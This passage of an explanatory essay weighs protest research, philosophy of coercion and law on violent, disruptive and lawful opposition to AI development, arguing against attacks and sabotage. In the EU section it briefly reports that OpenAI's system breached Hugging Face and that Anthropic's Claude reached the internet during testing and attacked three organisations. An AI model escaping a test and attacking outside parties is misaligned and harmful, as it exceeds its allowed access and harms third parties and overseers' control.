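Some older studies also found that violence or unrest brought gains. Wasow cites one in which violence by black Americans led, under certain conditions, to higher welfare spending, and another in which unrest helped persuade white leaders to support affirmative action. Other studies he cites found that governments responded to riots by spending more on police.

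Wasow and the Los Angeles researchers can both be right. A riot may bring out voters who share the rioters' grievance and live nearby, while repelling those who watch from a distance. The first group can decide a local vote on schools, but not a worldwide halt to AI, which needs the agreement of people in many countries who have never feared superintelligence and would hear of an attack only through the news. A riot by thousands of people after a notorious verdict is also very different from one man throwing a firebomb at a house.

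### Experiments on sympathy

Experiments avoid some of these problems, because the researcher decides who reads about violence and who doesn't. Orazani, Tabri and colleagues (2021) combined 16 results covering 4,598 people and found that nonviolence increased support for a movement by 0.25 standard deviations. This means a typical person who read about a nonviolent movement would be more supportive than about 60% of the comparison group. The effect of violence was −0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.19 to 0.12, so the experiments don't show whether violence slightly reduces support, slightly increases it or does nothing.

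Faunalytics' *Effective Advocacy For Animals Through Protest* describes one experiment with a similar result. Americans who saw a news report about peaceful environmental protesters became more supportive, unless they were Republicans. A report about violent protesters neither raised support nor turned people against the protesters' position.

A larger experiment, *Moral Logics of Support for Nonviolent Resistance*, surveyed more than 5,000 people in 33 countries in 2019 and found much more support for movements that used nonviolent tactics than for movements that used violent ones. People preferred nonviolence mainly because they thought it was morally better, not because they thought it was more effective. If that holds for AI, an attacker couldn't win people over by showing that his attack had worked.

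What people say after reading an article may differ from what they do, and these experiments mostly measure opinions of the violent group itself. An attacker might hope to help other groups instead. The more extreme part of a movement, which researchers call its *radical flank*, could make moderates look reasonable by contrast or tarnish them by association. The evidence is mixed. Wasow cites experiments by Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff in which extreme tactics reduced popular support for a movement. Some research on protest finds that peaceful methods are better at winning sympathy, but that disruptive and occasionally even violent ones are better at changing policy. In two national surveys that each questioned the same Americans more than once, Black Lives Matter had more support where protests took place, whether peaceful or violent, but individuals' support didn't change over time.

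### Failing and backfiring

Set side by side, the studies give more support to the claim that violence fails than to the claim that it backfires.

| Study | Did violence help? | Did it make things worse? |
|---|---|---|
| Stephan and Chenoweth | About half as often as nonviolence | Not measured |
| Abrahms | In three cases out of 42 | Not measured |
| Wasow | No | Yes, among white voters |
| Enos, Kaufman and Sands | Yes, among local voters | No |
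| Orazani and colleagues | No clear effect | No clear effect |

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay who had reviewed the research on protest reached a similar view. They were 90% confident that peaceful protests work and 80% confident that violent ones don't, but only 40% confident that violent protests backfire.

Other commenters on the essay suspected that the literature leans towards nonviolence. One thought that no academic wants to write a paper showing that violent protest works, and that no reviewer wants to approve one. The study of the Los Angeles riot appeared in a leading political science journal, so the bias can't be total, but it could still be large. The same commenter added that successful violent groups may frighten people out of calling them violent, so researchers would miss some of their victories. Another argued that historical accounts are biased in a similar way, because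 victorious revolutionaries justify or conceal what they did. This commenter gave the Weathermen as an example of successful violence. The American group carried out bombings in the 1970s, and some of its members later got desirable university posts. A third replied that a few members' careers are weak evidence of whether the group advanced its aims.

Even if publication bias is severe and violence wins concessions twice as often as it did in the studies, that would not make the case for attacking AI developers. The concessions in those studies were ones a single government could grant, such as independence, welfare spending or money for schools. No single company or government can grant a worldwide halt to AI, so if an attacker frightened one into stopping, the others would continue. This argument from replaceability doesn't depend on the history of protest, and it is the better reason to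 think that attacks would fail.

The claim that attacks would make extinction more likely is less certain. Wasow's results make it plausible, since a halt depends on persuading people who don't already share the fear, and violence seems to put those people off. But a shift of a few points in an American election doesn't establish that attacks would measurably change the risk of extinction. Campaigners who say that violence would "catastrophically backfire", as *Rejecting Violence* does, claim more than anyone knows. A potential attacker has even less support, because he needs evidence that his attack would reduce the danger, and the research contains almost none.

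### What lawful opposition has achieved

Lawful opposition has blocked and delayed data centre projects. Roytburg cites Data Center Watch, a research project that tracks local opposition, which found that over two years such opposition blocked at least $18 billion worth of projects in the United States and delayed another $46 billion. At least 142 groups in 24 states were organising against data centres. Heatmap Pro found that developers cancelled 25 projects in 2025 after local objections, four times as many as in 2024, and 21 of those cancellations came in the second half of the year.

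These opponents seldom mention extinction. They object to higher electricity bills, noise, falling property values and water use, which came up in more than 40% of the disputed projects. The sociologist Alex Hanna told Roytburg that most people who are angry about AI are ordinary consumers, and that lumping them with those who fear extinction misses what drives the anger. A violent campaign in the name of preventing extinction would therefore risk embarrassing a much larger group who had nothing to do with it. In Indianapolis, for example, the neighbourhood group that had opposed a data centre condemned a shooting.

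Comparing the two records is not a controlled test, since many more people have gone to planning meetings than have attacked anyone. Yudkowsky's argument also applies to lawful victories. A developer who loses one site may build on another, and a town without data centres is no safer from a superintelligence built elsewhere. Research on peaceful protest has the same limit. *Do Protests Work?* finds good evidence that peaceful demonstrations change votes and attitudes. It includes a study which found that places with good weather on the first Earth Day in 1970 had fewer birth defects a decade later. But a country can reduce its own pollution without anyone else's agreement, whereas stopping AI development at home would not protect it from a superintelligence built abroad.

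Lawful opposition can, however, develop into the kind of international rule that Yudkowsky wants. He recalls people asking his opinion of their proposal to ban new data centres nationally until the country had sensible regulations. He replied that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from another country. They later added a provision to stop exports of AI chips to countries without similar regulations, which moved the proposal closer to an international one. Yudkowsky says only that his words may plausibly have had some effect.

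## Blockades, sabotage and other pressure short of violence against people

Boycotts, hunger strikes, blockades and sabotage go further than speaking at a planning meeting but stop short of attacking a person. Someone who accepts every argument against hurting AI developers may still think these tactics are permissible, or even required. Opponents often object that such pressure is coercive, and assessing that objection requires deciding what coercion is and whether it is always wrong.

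### Threats, offers and the baseline

Most philosophers who write about coercion start from a 1969 essay by Nozick. On his account, coercion means threatening to make an action worse for someone, who then gives it up at least partly to avoid the threatened consequence. "Your money or your life" is a threat, while "Work for me and I'll pay you" is an offer, because refusing it leaves the other person no worse off. E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* notes that Nozick speaks of coercion only when the target gives in, so a demand that an AI company ignores is at most attempted coercion.

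Whether a proposal would make someone worse off depends on the situation it is compared with, called the *baseline*. Nozick chose the normal and expected course of events, but "expected" can mean what people predict or what morality requires. He imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and then proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is the daily beating the slave predicts, but a threat if the baseline is never being beaten, which is what the slave is owed. Nozick treats it as a threat.

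Harry Frankfurt, another American philosopher, thought the expected course of events was too unstable to serve as a baseline. The ethics handout *Coercion* (2026) repeats an example in which a merchant raises his prices. This leaves his customers worse off than before, but he is only making them a worse offer. Frankfurt's baseline is how things would stand without the contribution of the person making the proposal. Without the merchant, the customers would have no goods at all, so he is not threatening them. Other philosophers, including Alan Wertheimer, use a *moralised* baseline, under which a proposal is a threat if it would leave someone worse off than he has a right to be.

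Suppose a campaign tells an AI company to stop its research or face one of the tactics below. The table applies each baseline to that demand.

| Tactic | Worse off than the company expected? | Worse off than if the campaigners weren't there? | Worse off than it has a right to be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticism and stigma | Yes, if it is new | Yes | Not if it is honest |
| Boycott | Yes | No | No |
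| Strike | Yes | No | Not unless the workers break a binding promise |
| Hunger strike | Yes, if its leaders care | Yes, if its leaders care | No |
| Blocking a door | Yes | Yes | Yes, in ordinary cases |
| Damaging property | Yes | Yes | Yes, in ordinary cases |
| Threatening to injure staff | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the expected baseline, almost every tactic counts as a threat, even a boycott, although nobody is obliged to buy from a company. Under Frankfurt's baseline, boycotts and strikes don't count, because customers and workers only withdraw what they had been supplying, but honest criticism does count whenever the critic would drop it in return for a concession. The moralised baseline comes closest to identifying the tactics that need a special justification.

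It also makes what counts as coercion depend on the dispute about AI. A campaigner can argue that no company has a right to endanger everyone, so a blockade takes away nothing it is owed. A footnote in *Coercive Wage Offers* records the suggestion that the baseline should include overall well-being as well as rights, which would make her argument even easier. But even if the company has no right to build superintelligence, its cleaners still have a right to leave the building. And the company's lacking that right doesn't show that any passer-by may stop it.

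Some obstruction isn't coercion under any of these accounts. A group that blocks a door without demanding anything prevents work directly, without pressuring anyone to choose to stop. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, objects to the tradition of treating coercion as pressure on someone's will. He focuses instead on the coercer's power to enforce a demand, typically the kind of power that states have. On that view, a few protesters whom the police can carry away have little coercive power, and far less than the officers who remove them.

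### Where the groups draw the line

PauseAI bans violence and lawbreaking by anyone at its protests, and PauseAI US has volunteers sign an agreement to follow both rules. PauseAI US describes its purpose as delivering "a moral message, never a threat". In a statement posted with WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, it says it checks protesters' signs and turns away any that someone could read as suggesting violence, such as pictures of blood. A volunteer makes sure that nobody blocks the pavement.

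Volunteers can apply a rule against lawbreaking without debating what counts as violence. But such a rule also lets the state decide which protests are acceptable. The black students who sat at segregated lunch counters in the American South in 1960 would have broken PauseAI's rule, and few people now think they did wrong.

Stop AI allows lawbreaking but not violence. In its published proposal, the group plans to win a permanent ban through blockades and ordinary protest, promises "We will never turn violent", and pledges to condemn anyone who does. Because it counts property damage as violence, its promise rules out sabotage too. Amnesty International's *Civil Disobedience Toolkit* (2024) instead defines nonviolent direct action as action that uses no physical force against an individual, doesn't make others fear immediate violence and doesn't advocate violence or discrimination. Under that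 definition, breaking a machine in an empty building might be nonviolent, but doing it in front of a frightened guard would not.

Other groups break the law over AI without mentioning extinction. In August 2026, more than 30 student activists occupied the lobby of a Washington building that houses an OpenAI office. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* that police ended the protest after two hours and arrested 13 people for unlawful entry. The climate group Sunrise Movement and the anti-AI group QuitGPT organised the protest. One student spoke about jobs, drinking water and technology companies' influence on elections.

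### Does a hunger strike coerce?

In 2025, Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. He demanded that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, meet him, acknowledge the danger of extinction and call for an end to AI development. According to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*, he ended the strike after 30 days without a reply because his "body was beginning to shut down". Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet held a similar strike outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. They asked only for a public statement that the company would stop releasing more advanced models if its competitors did the same.

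A commenter on *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* called hunger strikes "borderline violent" because a striker's death would burden AI developers with guilt. But a hunger striker uses no force against anyone else, so a strike isn't violence in either sense of the word. It may still be coercion. The striker says, in effect, that he will die outside the company's door unless it changes course. The executive would face no such death without him, so the demand is a threat by Frankfurt's baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* describes an even broader account, under which Smith would be coercing Jones if he offered to change television habits that Jones disapproved of in exchange for a fee. A hunger strike has the same structure, with much more at stake.

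Still, the executive has no right that strangers eat or that their choices never trouble him, so the strike takes nothing he is entitled to and, on the moralised baseline, isn't a threat. That seems right when the demand is that he meet the striker or speak publicly. A strike can still be manipulative if the striker exaggerates his danger or plays on the feelings of a particular person who can't grant the demand. And if thousands of strikers on opposite sides vowed to die over the same policy, giving way to whoever suffered most would be a poor way to decide it. These are reasons for a company or government not to yield automatically, but they don't show that the striker wrongs anyone by asking.

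### The OpenAI blockade and the necessity defence

On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told them they were on private property and could continue protesting on the public pavement a few feet away. They refused to move.

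One of them, retired teacher Wynd Kaufmyn, became the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco. Her lawyer planned to argue *necessity*, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a more serious harm. The defence subpoenaed Altman to testify, but a court quashed the subpoena. Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher at Berkeley who has long warned of the dangers of AI, did testify. The jury convicted Kaufmyn of all four misdemeanours.

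Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports that the judge sentenced her to 14 days in jail, of which she would serve about seven, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from the headquarters. She could settle her fines with 128 hours of community service. Her lawyer said the judge had dismissed the charge of interfering with a business because of First Amendment issues.

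Stop AI had high hopes for the necessity defence. Kirchner and Reichstadter planned to use it for blockades in 2024. When Stop AI announced a trial date, it said they would argue that their actions were justified "because OpenAI is building something that could kill everyone". In *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI*, an organiser suggested that if the defence succeeded, the group might be free to keep blocking AI offices and data centres. An acquittal would not have given the group that freedom, because one jury's verdict doesn't bind the next.

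The defence is hard to win because it was made for emergencies in which breaking the law directly prevents the harm, as when a hiker breaks into a cabin to escape a blizzard. California also requires that the defendant had no adequate legal alternative. In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), a federal appeals court went further and refused the defence to anyone who breaks one law to protest about something else, partly because they can always petition Congress. That ruling doesn't bind California's own courts, but its reasoning fits the OpenAI case, because sitting in front of a door for part of a day can at best persuade other people to prevent extinction.

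In British climate cases, much depends on the judge and jury. Two students who supported Just Stop Oil sprayed orange paint on an Oxford library building. Before their trial, the judge ruled out defences based on proportionality and on the belief that the owner would have consented, according to the group (Just Stop Oil, 2026). Both students received suspended sentences. In November 2026, a London jury acquitted five activists of conspiring to smash windows at Rupert Murdoch's newspaper headquarters, according to Extinction Rebellion UK's *Jury declares protestors not guilty of conspiracy in “Victory for common sense”* (2026). Juries don't give reasons, so the acquittal doesn't show that the jurors approved of smashing windows.

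### Civil disobedience and democratic decision

A blockade is easier to defend morally as an appeal to other citizens than as an emergency measure. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the American philosopher John Rawls defined civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and conscientious breach of law, usually meant to change a law or policy. Participants act openly and accept the legal consequences, which shows that they respect the legal system as a whole and are trying to persuade the majority. Rawls thought such protest could be justified when the injustice was serious and clear, ordinary appeals had failed, and other groups with equally good grounds could protest in the same way without causing a breakdown of law.

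Much of what Kaufmyn did fits this description. She acted openly, hurt nobody, stayed to face arrest and told reporters before her trial that she was "willing to accept the consequences". It is harder to show that the injustice she opposed is clear. Rawls meant violations that citizens can readily recognise, such as denying a minority the vote, and he thought disputes over economic policy were usually too complicated to qualify. Whether AI will kill everyone is also disputed, and the dispute is about technology. A campaigner might answer that imposing even a modest risk of death on people without their consent is a clear enough wrong, whatever the exact probability.

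Rawls also warned that interfering with other people's liberties makes a protest look less like an appeal and more like a threat. Stop AI's proposal has elements of both. It describes blockades as a way to alert the public, but it also predicts that a small group could "very easily" stop the development of advanced AI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. If the barricades worked that way, they would stop development whether or not the majority had changed its mind.

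*Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) defends disruption as a civic responsibility and uses Kaufmyn's case as an example. Holdo cites the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who regarded civil disobedience as one way citizens keep a democracy alive, and the political theorist Clarissa Hayward, who argues that disruption forces people to confront things they have a motive to ignore. This is a good reply to the view that democracy consists only of elections. Nobody voted on whether to build superintelligence, and most of the people it might kill live in countries with no say over the companies building it.

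Stop AI makes the stronger claim that it is carrying out the people's will. It cites a 2023 poll in which 63% of Americans said regulators should actively prevent superintelligence. Its organiser admits that answering a poll takes little commitment. Stop AI's demands also go far beyond what the poll asked about, and include destroying every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, and banning all AI-generated text and images. A majority could want superintelligence prevented and still reject these demands.

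A blockade is compatible with democratic decision-making if the majority can consider the protest and still decide against it. A sit-in that ends with arrests the same day leaves the decision with the majority and gives people a reason to reconsider it. An indefinite blockade that shut down an industry would let whoever could keep the buildings closed decide instead. People who believe that AI will save millions of lives could then claim the same right to close its critics' offices. Kaufmyn herself has begun protesting at San Francisco's City Hall because, she says, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies".

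### Uncivil disobedience and sabotage

Some philosophers think Rawls asks too much of protesters. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas defends some uncivil disobedience, meaning principled lawbreaking that is secret, evasive, destructive or deliberately offensive. People who hid escaped slaves, for example, acted in secret and tried to avoid punishment, with good reason. Delmas argues that the principles philosophers use to support a duty to obey the law, such as fairness and the duty to rescue people in danger, can also support a duty to break it. She still expects those who resist to respect other people's basic interests.

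A saboteur who fears AI could appeal to the duty of rescue, but her case differs from that of people who hid fugitives. They saved someone in front of them and could see that they had done so, while she acts on a disputed prediction that outsiders can't check because she works in secret.

Andreas Malm, a Swedish scholar of human ecology, makes the best-known modern case for sabotage in *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (2021). He argues that decades of peaceful climate protest have not stopped investment in fossil fuels, and that activists should damage fossil fuel equipment until investors stop funding it or governments ban it. Malm accepts that destroying property is violence, but considers it different in kind from violence against people, which he rejects. The strategy is openly coercive, since he wants owners to expect further losses if they keep building.

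His argument is weaker when applied to AI. Each tonne of carbon left underground reduces warming slightly, so closing one fossil fuel site helps even if others stay open. But closing one AI site does little, because a superintelligence built at another would be just as dangerous. Even Arridge's argument for sabotage applies only to damage that would actually protect someone.

The owner's rights are a real objection to sabotage, but they are easier to override than a person's right to life. If wrecking one empty building would certainly prevent extinction, hardly anyone would object on behalf of its owner. But sabotage also endangers people who never agreed to the risk, and their rights are stronger than the owner's. A saboteur may wrongly believe that the building is empty, and firefighters have to come even if it is. *Rejecting Violence* adds that hospitals and emergency services may rely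 on the same computing systems as AI companies, so damage could kill patients far away.

Other objections concern results. Owners may lawfully use some force to protect their property, so a confrontation over equipment can end with someone injured. Activists who fail with small acts of damage may also be tempted to try larger ones. The public may not distinguish between damaging property and violence against people. A small number of arsons and acts of sabotage, a few of which injured people, brought the word "ecoterrorist" into common use, although most environmentalists have never damaged anything. Some research on protest also suggests that destroying property can reduce support for a movement.

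It is unclear how easily people move from disobedience to violence. Stop AI says it warned the police and AI companies about Kirchner's alleged turn against nonviolence, but one case is weak evidence about other protesters who block entrances. PauseAI argues in its *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) that organised, peaceful movements prevent violence, because without them desperate people would act alone with nobody urging restraint. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, told Goldman something similar. Both groups have an obvious interest in this theory, and nobody has tested it.

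If a particular act of sabotage were safe, effective and popular, the objections about results would no longer apply, and the main one left would be that it violates the owner's rights. The case against sabotage therefore depends more on evidence than the case against killing does.

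## Why force used by a state under law is judged differently

Many campaigners who condemn sabotage of AI laboratories want a law that would close them. If a company defied that law, a court would fine it, and if its directors continued, police would eventually enter the building and arrest anyone who resisted. Yudkowsky accepts this in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, recalling the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head, since a person who won't pay faces a fine, then jail, then a bullet if he tries to escape. Someone who supports a ban but opposes private attacks therefore needs a reason to treat the two kinds of force differently.

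In his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*, the German sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a human community that successfully claims a monopoly on the legitimate use of physical force within a territory. Everyone else may use force only as far as the state allows, such as when a shopkeeper lawfully fights off a robber. People may accept a state's claim out of custom, devotion to a leader or belief in its legal rules. Weber was describing this acceptance, and his definition does not address whether it is justified.

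### Force that people can see coming

Yudkowsky argues that lawful force is different because, in a well-run state, it is predictable and avoidable, and lawmakers intend it to be. A taxpayer knows that if she pays, nobody will shoot her. Lawful force also comes from a few sources, such as a country, a state, a county and a city, whose rules almost anyone can learn, whereas nobody can learn the private rules of every stranger who might throw a firebomb. Yudkowsky accepts that avoidable force can still be unjust. A peasant who must hand over two-thirds of his harvest suffers an injustice, but he is better off than one who can't tell what will get him killed.

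An important difference for an AI engineer is that she can avoid all force under a ban by stopping work, whereas an attacker may injure her for work that was legal when she did it. An order to stop also deprives her of much less than an attack does, so whoever gives the order doesn't have to show that she has lost her right to life.

But predictability alone doesn't distinguish states from everyone else. Suppose a group announced that it would burn down any laboratory that trained a model above a stated size. Its rule would be clear, and a company could avoid attack by obeying it. Yudkowsky could answer that only a few people should use force, but he would then need a reason to exclude this group.

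Some states also fail Yudkowsky's test. One of his readers, who had lived in Russia, found the distinction unintuitive and described a fraud law so broad that it covers almost any business, which lets officials prosecute whomever they like and call it the rule of law. Yudkowsky limits his claim to "a high-functioning ideal state", so the example doesn't refute him, but it does mean that he has defended only a certain kind of law, not everything governments do.

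### Judges in their own cause

The English philosopher John Locke gave a different reason in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689). He thought that without a government, everyone would have the right to punish wrongdoers, and so would be a judge in their own case. People would go easy on themselves and their friends, and anger would make them too harsh with others. They would lack a settled, known law, an impartial judge, and enough power to carry out the judge's decisions. Locke held that people set up governments to provide these things, and in return give up their private right to punish.

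An attacker decides for himself what counts as recklessness, whether a particular developer is guilty of it and how she should be punished, and she gets no hearing. The newsletter Nablatheta points out that in a working legal system, even a weak and unarmed person can sue a huge corporation and win.

Locke's argument also counts against letting AI companies judge their own safety. Amodei has compared outside monitoring of Anthropic to bank supervision. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that bank regulators are effective only because the government backs them with serious penalties, and that nobody can rely on the AI industry to restrain itself.

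Locke allowed private force in some cases. A traveller carrying almost no money may still kill a robber who threatens him with a sword, because he has no time to fetch a magistrate and no court could restore his life. He may not kill a man who merely refuses to return £100 left in his care, because a court can recover the money. Extinction would also be irreparable, but campaigners, unlike the traveller, have time to go to courts and legislatures.

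### Binding everyone on equal terms

Locke's reason depends on people being biased, but Kant's, in *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), would apply even if everyone were fair-minded, because well-meaning people still disagree about what justice requires. If each person may enforce her own view, everyone else is subject to her private judgement. Kant held that no individual can impose an obligation on everybody simply by deciding to. He thought only a public authority, acting in the name of all and under laws that apply to all, can coerce people without making some of them subject to others. The argument about fallible judgement would not apply to an attacker who never made a mistake, but Kant would still object that nobody had authorised him to decide.

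Applying the same rules to every company also matters in practice. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, quotes Amodei's warning that even if most companies operate safely, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public. A law gives each company some assurance that its rivals must stop too, which an attack on one company can't do. Amodei has a commercial interest in rules that slow his competitors, but that doesn't weaken the argument.

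Actual laws often fall short of Kant's ideal because powerful groups write them for their own benefit. Kant nevertheless held that subjects may never rebel, even against a tyrant, and may only criticise their rulers openly. Few philosophers now accept such an absolute ban on rebellion.

### A say for the people coerced

Democratic theorists add that people should have a say in the rules that bind them. Thomas Christiano, an American political philosopher, argues in *The Constitution of Equality* (2008) that because people disagree about justice and all have biases, giving them an equal vote treats them as equals in a way everyone can see. Someone who overrides the result by force acts as though his judgement counts for more than anybody else's. An AI developer can vote and lobby against a ban, challenge it in court, and campaign for its repeal after it passes, but she has no comparable influence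 over an attacker.

A vote can't justify everything, and Christiano himself denies that a majority may take away a minority's basic rights. Votes also exclude some of the people they affect. AI could kill a farmer in Kenya who has no say in whether American companies build it, which is a serious objection to leaving the decision to American voters. But this objection doesn't justify someone who uses violence to stop AI, because the farmer didn't choose that person to act for him either.

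### Does a uniform change anything?

Huemer rejects all these explanations in *The Problem of Political Authority* (2013). He imagines a village plagued by vandals. You catch some of them at gunpoint and lock them in your basement, then demand payment from your neighbours and threaten to lock up anyone who refuses. The neighbours would call you a kidnapper and an extortionist, yet a government that runs prisons and collects taxes does much the same. Huemer doesn't think voting removes the problem. If your colleagues vote over drinks that you should pay for everyone, they don't gain a right to force you. He concludes that officials may coerce people only where a private person may do the same.

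Yudkowsky grants part of this, saying that a bullet does no less damage when a man in uniform fires it. Huemer's critics think the village story leaves out what matters most, which is that the man with the basement answers to no court and nobody can vote him out. Huemer replies that fair procedures can make coercion less bad without giving anyone a right to use it.

Even if Huemer is right, a ban can be justified where a firebombing can't. He accepts that a passenger in a sinking lifeboat may force the others to bail water if everyone would otherwise drown, but not to obey orders unrelated to the emergency. If AI is a danger of that kind, officials may coerce its developers for the same reason. An injunction that follows a hearing and applies to every company does less harm than a firebomb thrown at one house, and is more likely to work. A single moral standard for officials and private citizens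 can therefore permit the injunction and forbid the firebomb. Under that standard, however, supporters of a ban can't justify it just by showing that most people want it.

Nozick, a libertarian, gives another reason to reject private enforcement. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* he argues that people may resist anyone who judges their guilt by an unreliable or unfair procedure, and that an agency protecting them may forbid others to use such procedures on them. On this view, a developer could object to an attacker's secret verdict on her even if it were correct.

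### What the law may not do

Under each of these explanations, there are still limits on what a government may do. In Foot's example, a judge has an innocent man executed to calm a riot, and his public office doesn't make the killing acceptable. A state that imprisoned engineers' families, or killed one researcher to frighten the rest, would violate the same constraints as a private attacker.

The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in *The Morality of Law* (1964) that rules must be public, clear and possible to obey, and should apply to future conduct. The Russian fraud law in the reader's account fails Fuller's standard because people can't avoid breaking it. A ban on training powerful models would fail it too if prosecutors charged people for training done before the ban passed. Due process requires that an accused person learn the charge and answer it before an impartial decision-maker.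 Courts still convict innocent people, but they can release a prisoner and pay compensation when they discover the mistake. Penalties should fit the offence, so an engineer who files a safety report late shouldn't face the same sentence as an executive who secretly trains a forbidden system.

### Europe's powers over AI companies

The European Union already has coercive powers over companies that provide general-purpose AI models, the kind behind today's chatbots. Article 93 of its AI Act covers restrictions on models, and Article 101 covers fines. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* sets out the procedure and has been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

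| What the Commission may do | When | Protection for the company |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect a model, including its source code and internal numbers | To evaluate it | The Commission must specify the access it wants, and the company can challenge an outside expert's independence |
| Require measures to reduce a risk | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern | The company can offer commitments of its own, which the Commission may accept and make binding |
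| Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Where necessary and appropriate | The Court of Justice can review the decision |
| Keep a model off the market before opening a case | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of a breach | The Court of Justice can review the decision |
| Impose a fine | The company broke the rules intentionally or negligently | The company sees the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to reply |

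The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could pay up to €600 million. The Commission must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted, and the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Recital 169 of the Act, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces on its website, makes every Commission decision under the Act subject to review by that court.

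Officials must prove that a developer is at fault before they fine her, but they can recall her product because it is dangerous, without using physical force on her. A recall therefore avoids much of the dispute about whether an honestly mistaken developer is liable to defensive harm.

The powers are still intrusive. Inspectors may demand as much access as the company's own employees have, and may make the company switch off logs that would record what they looked at. The company can also receive an urgent order before it has had a full chance to respond. This sacrifices some due process for speed, which is easier to defend when the order temporarily keeps a product off the market than when it puts someone in prison.

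These powers may soon be tested. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face is the subject of California's lawsuit, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had similarly reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open in December or slip to January. As of 6 December the Commission said it had only asked for information and was assessing the replies. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during tests. If they are right, the Act may offer little protection against a system that becomes dangerous before anyone sells it.

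### Amodei's proposal to block training

In his November proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a halt to AI development as infeasible and undesirable but wants legislation to slow it down. According to Stanton, Amodei would let the government block a leading model's training or use inside the company, as well as its release, if the model posed an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants officials to follow a "well-defined administrative process" so that they can't make arbitrary or secret decisions.

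That safeguard matters because an official who can block any model can also punish a company for its politics or favour its rival. The law would have to define unacceptable risk. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential draft bill from Anthropic, which Politico obtained in October. Under the bill, a model could be blocked only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. A high threshold protects ordinary products from interference, but officials would still need a way to predict the harm from a system that nobody has built. A company that writes its own threshold is also, again, judging its own case.

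Other forms of legal coercion could work alongside a power to block. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's view that individual states should generally be free to pass stricter laws, and that a company that complied with the rules should still have to pay for harm it carelessly causes. Mowshowitz agrees with both points, though he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate. He and Amodei both think liability alone is not enough.

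### If the law is captured or refuses to act

One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that legitimate force doesn't always come from the state. The reader's example was the English Civil War of the 1640s, in which Parliament fought King Charles I. The reader argued that Parliament's force was legitimate because Parliament followed norms that the Crown was violating, not because Parliament was already part of the state. The reader added that a government hostile to accountability will itself use force capriciously.

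Parliament's war against Charles I is a good argument against the view that whoever controls the army is automatically in the right. It gives less support to a lone attacker, because Parliament was a partly elected body that stated its case in public and raised taxes and troops through known officials. Even so, when the army had purged Parliament and the remaining members put the king on trial in 1649, Charles reasonably asked what lawful authority they had to try him.

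Theories of resistance try to say when such a break with authority is justified. Locke thought that people may resist rulers who betray their trust, for example by governing according to whim, corrupting the people's representatives or abandoning the enforcement of the law. He expected them to do so only after a long series of abuses. Germany's constitution gives citizens a right to resist anyone who tries to abolish the constitutional order, if no other remedy is available. Contemporary philosophers often borrow further conditions from the ethics of war:

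- The regime is violating basic rights on a large scale.
- Lawful and peaceful means have failed or are closed.
- Resistance has a reasonable chance of success and won't do more harm than it prevents.
- The resisters use force only against people who are liable to it.
- There is good evidence that the people they claim to fight for support them.

Some philosophers are more permissive. Jason Brennan argues in *When All Else Fails* (2018) that people may defend themselves and others against officials on the same terms as against civilians. His argument removes a special protection for officials, but AI developers are mostly civilians, so it gives nobody a new reason to attack them.

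Critics of Yudkowsky's position worry that technology companies have enough money to corrupt the political process. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Stanton reports that American AI legislation has largely stalled, with Republicans following President Trump in resisting regulation. But *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators were working in September on a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, though it would also override state AI laws. Voters then gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, and the party's Senate leadership has promised to make AI a priority. One professor told Stanton that Trump's administration would veto anything Congress passed, while another thought some Republicans might cooperate. California has also taken OpenAI to court. Campaigners may well lose, but they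 can still seek change through the political and legal system.

A legislature that hears the warnings about advanced AI and votes against a ban has made a decision, perhaps a terrible one, but the vote doesn't prove that the system is corrupt. If every defeat counted as proof of corruption, no law would bind the people who had voted against it.

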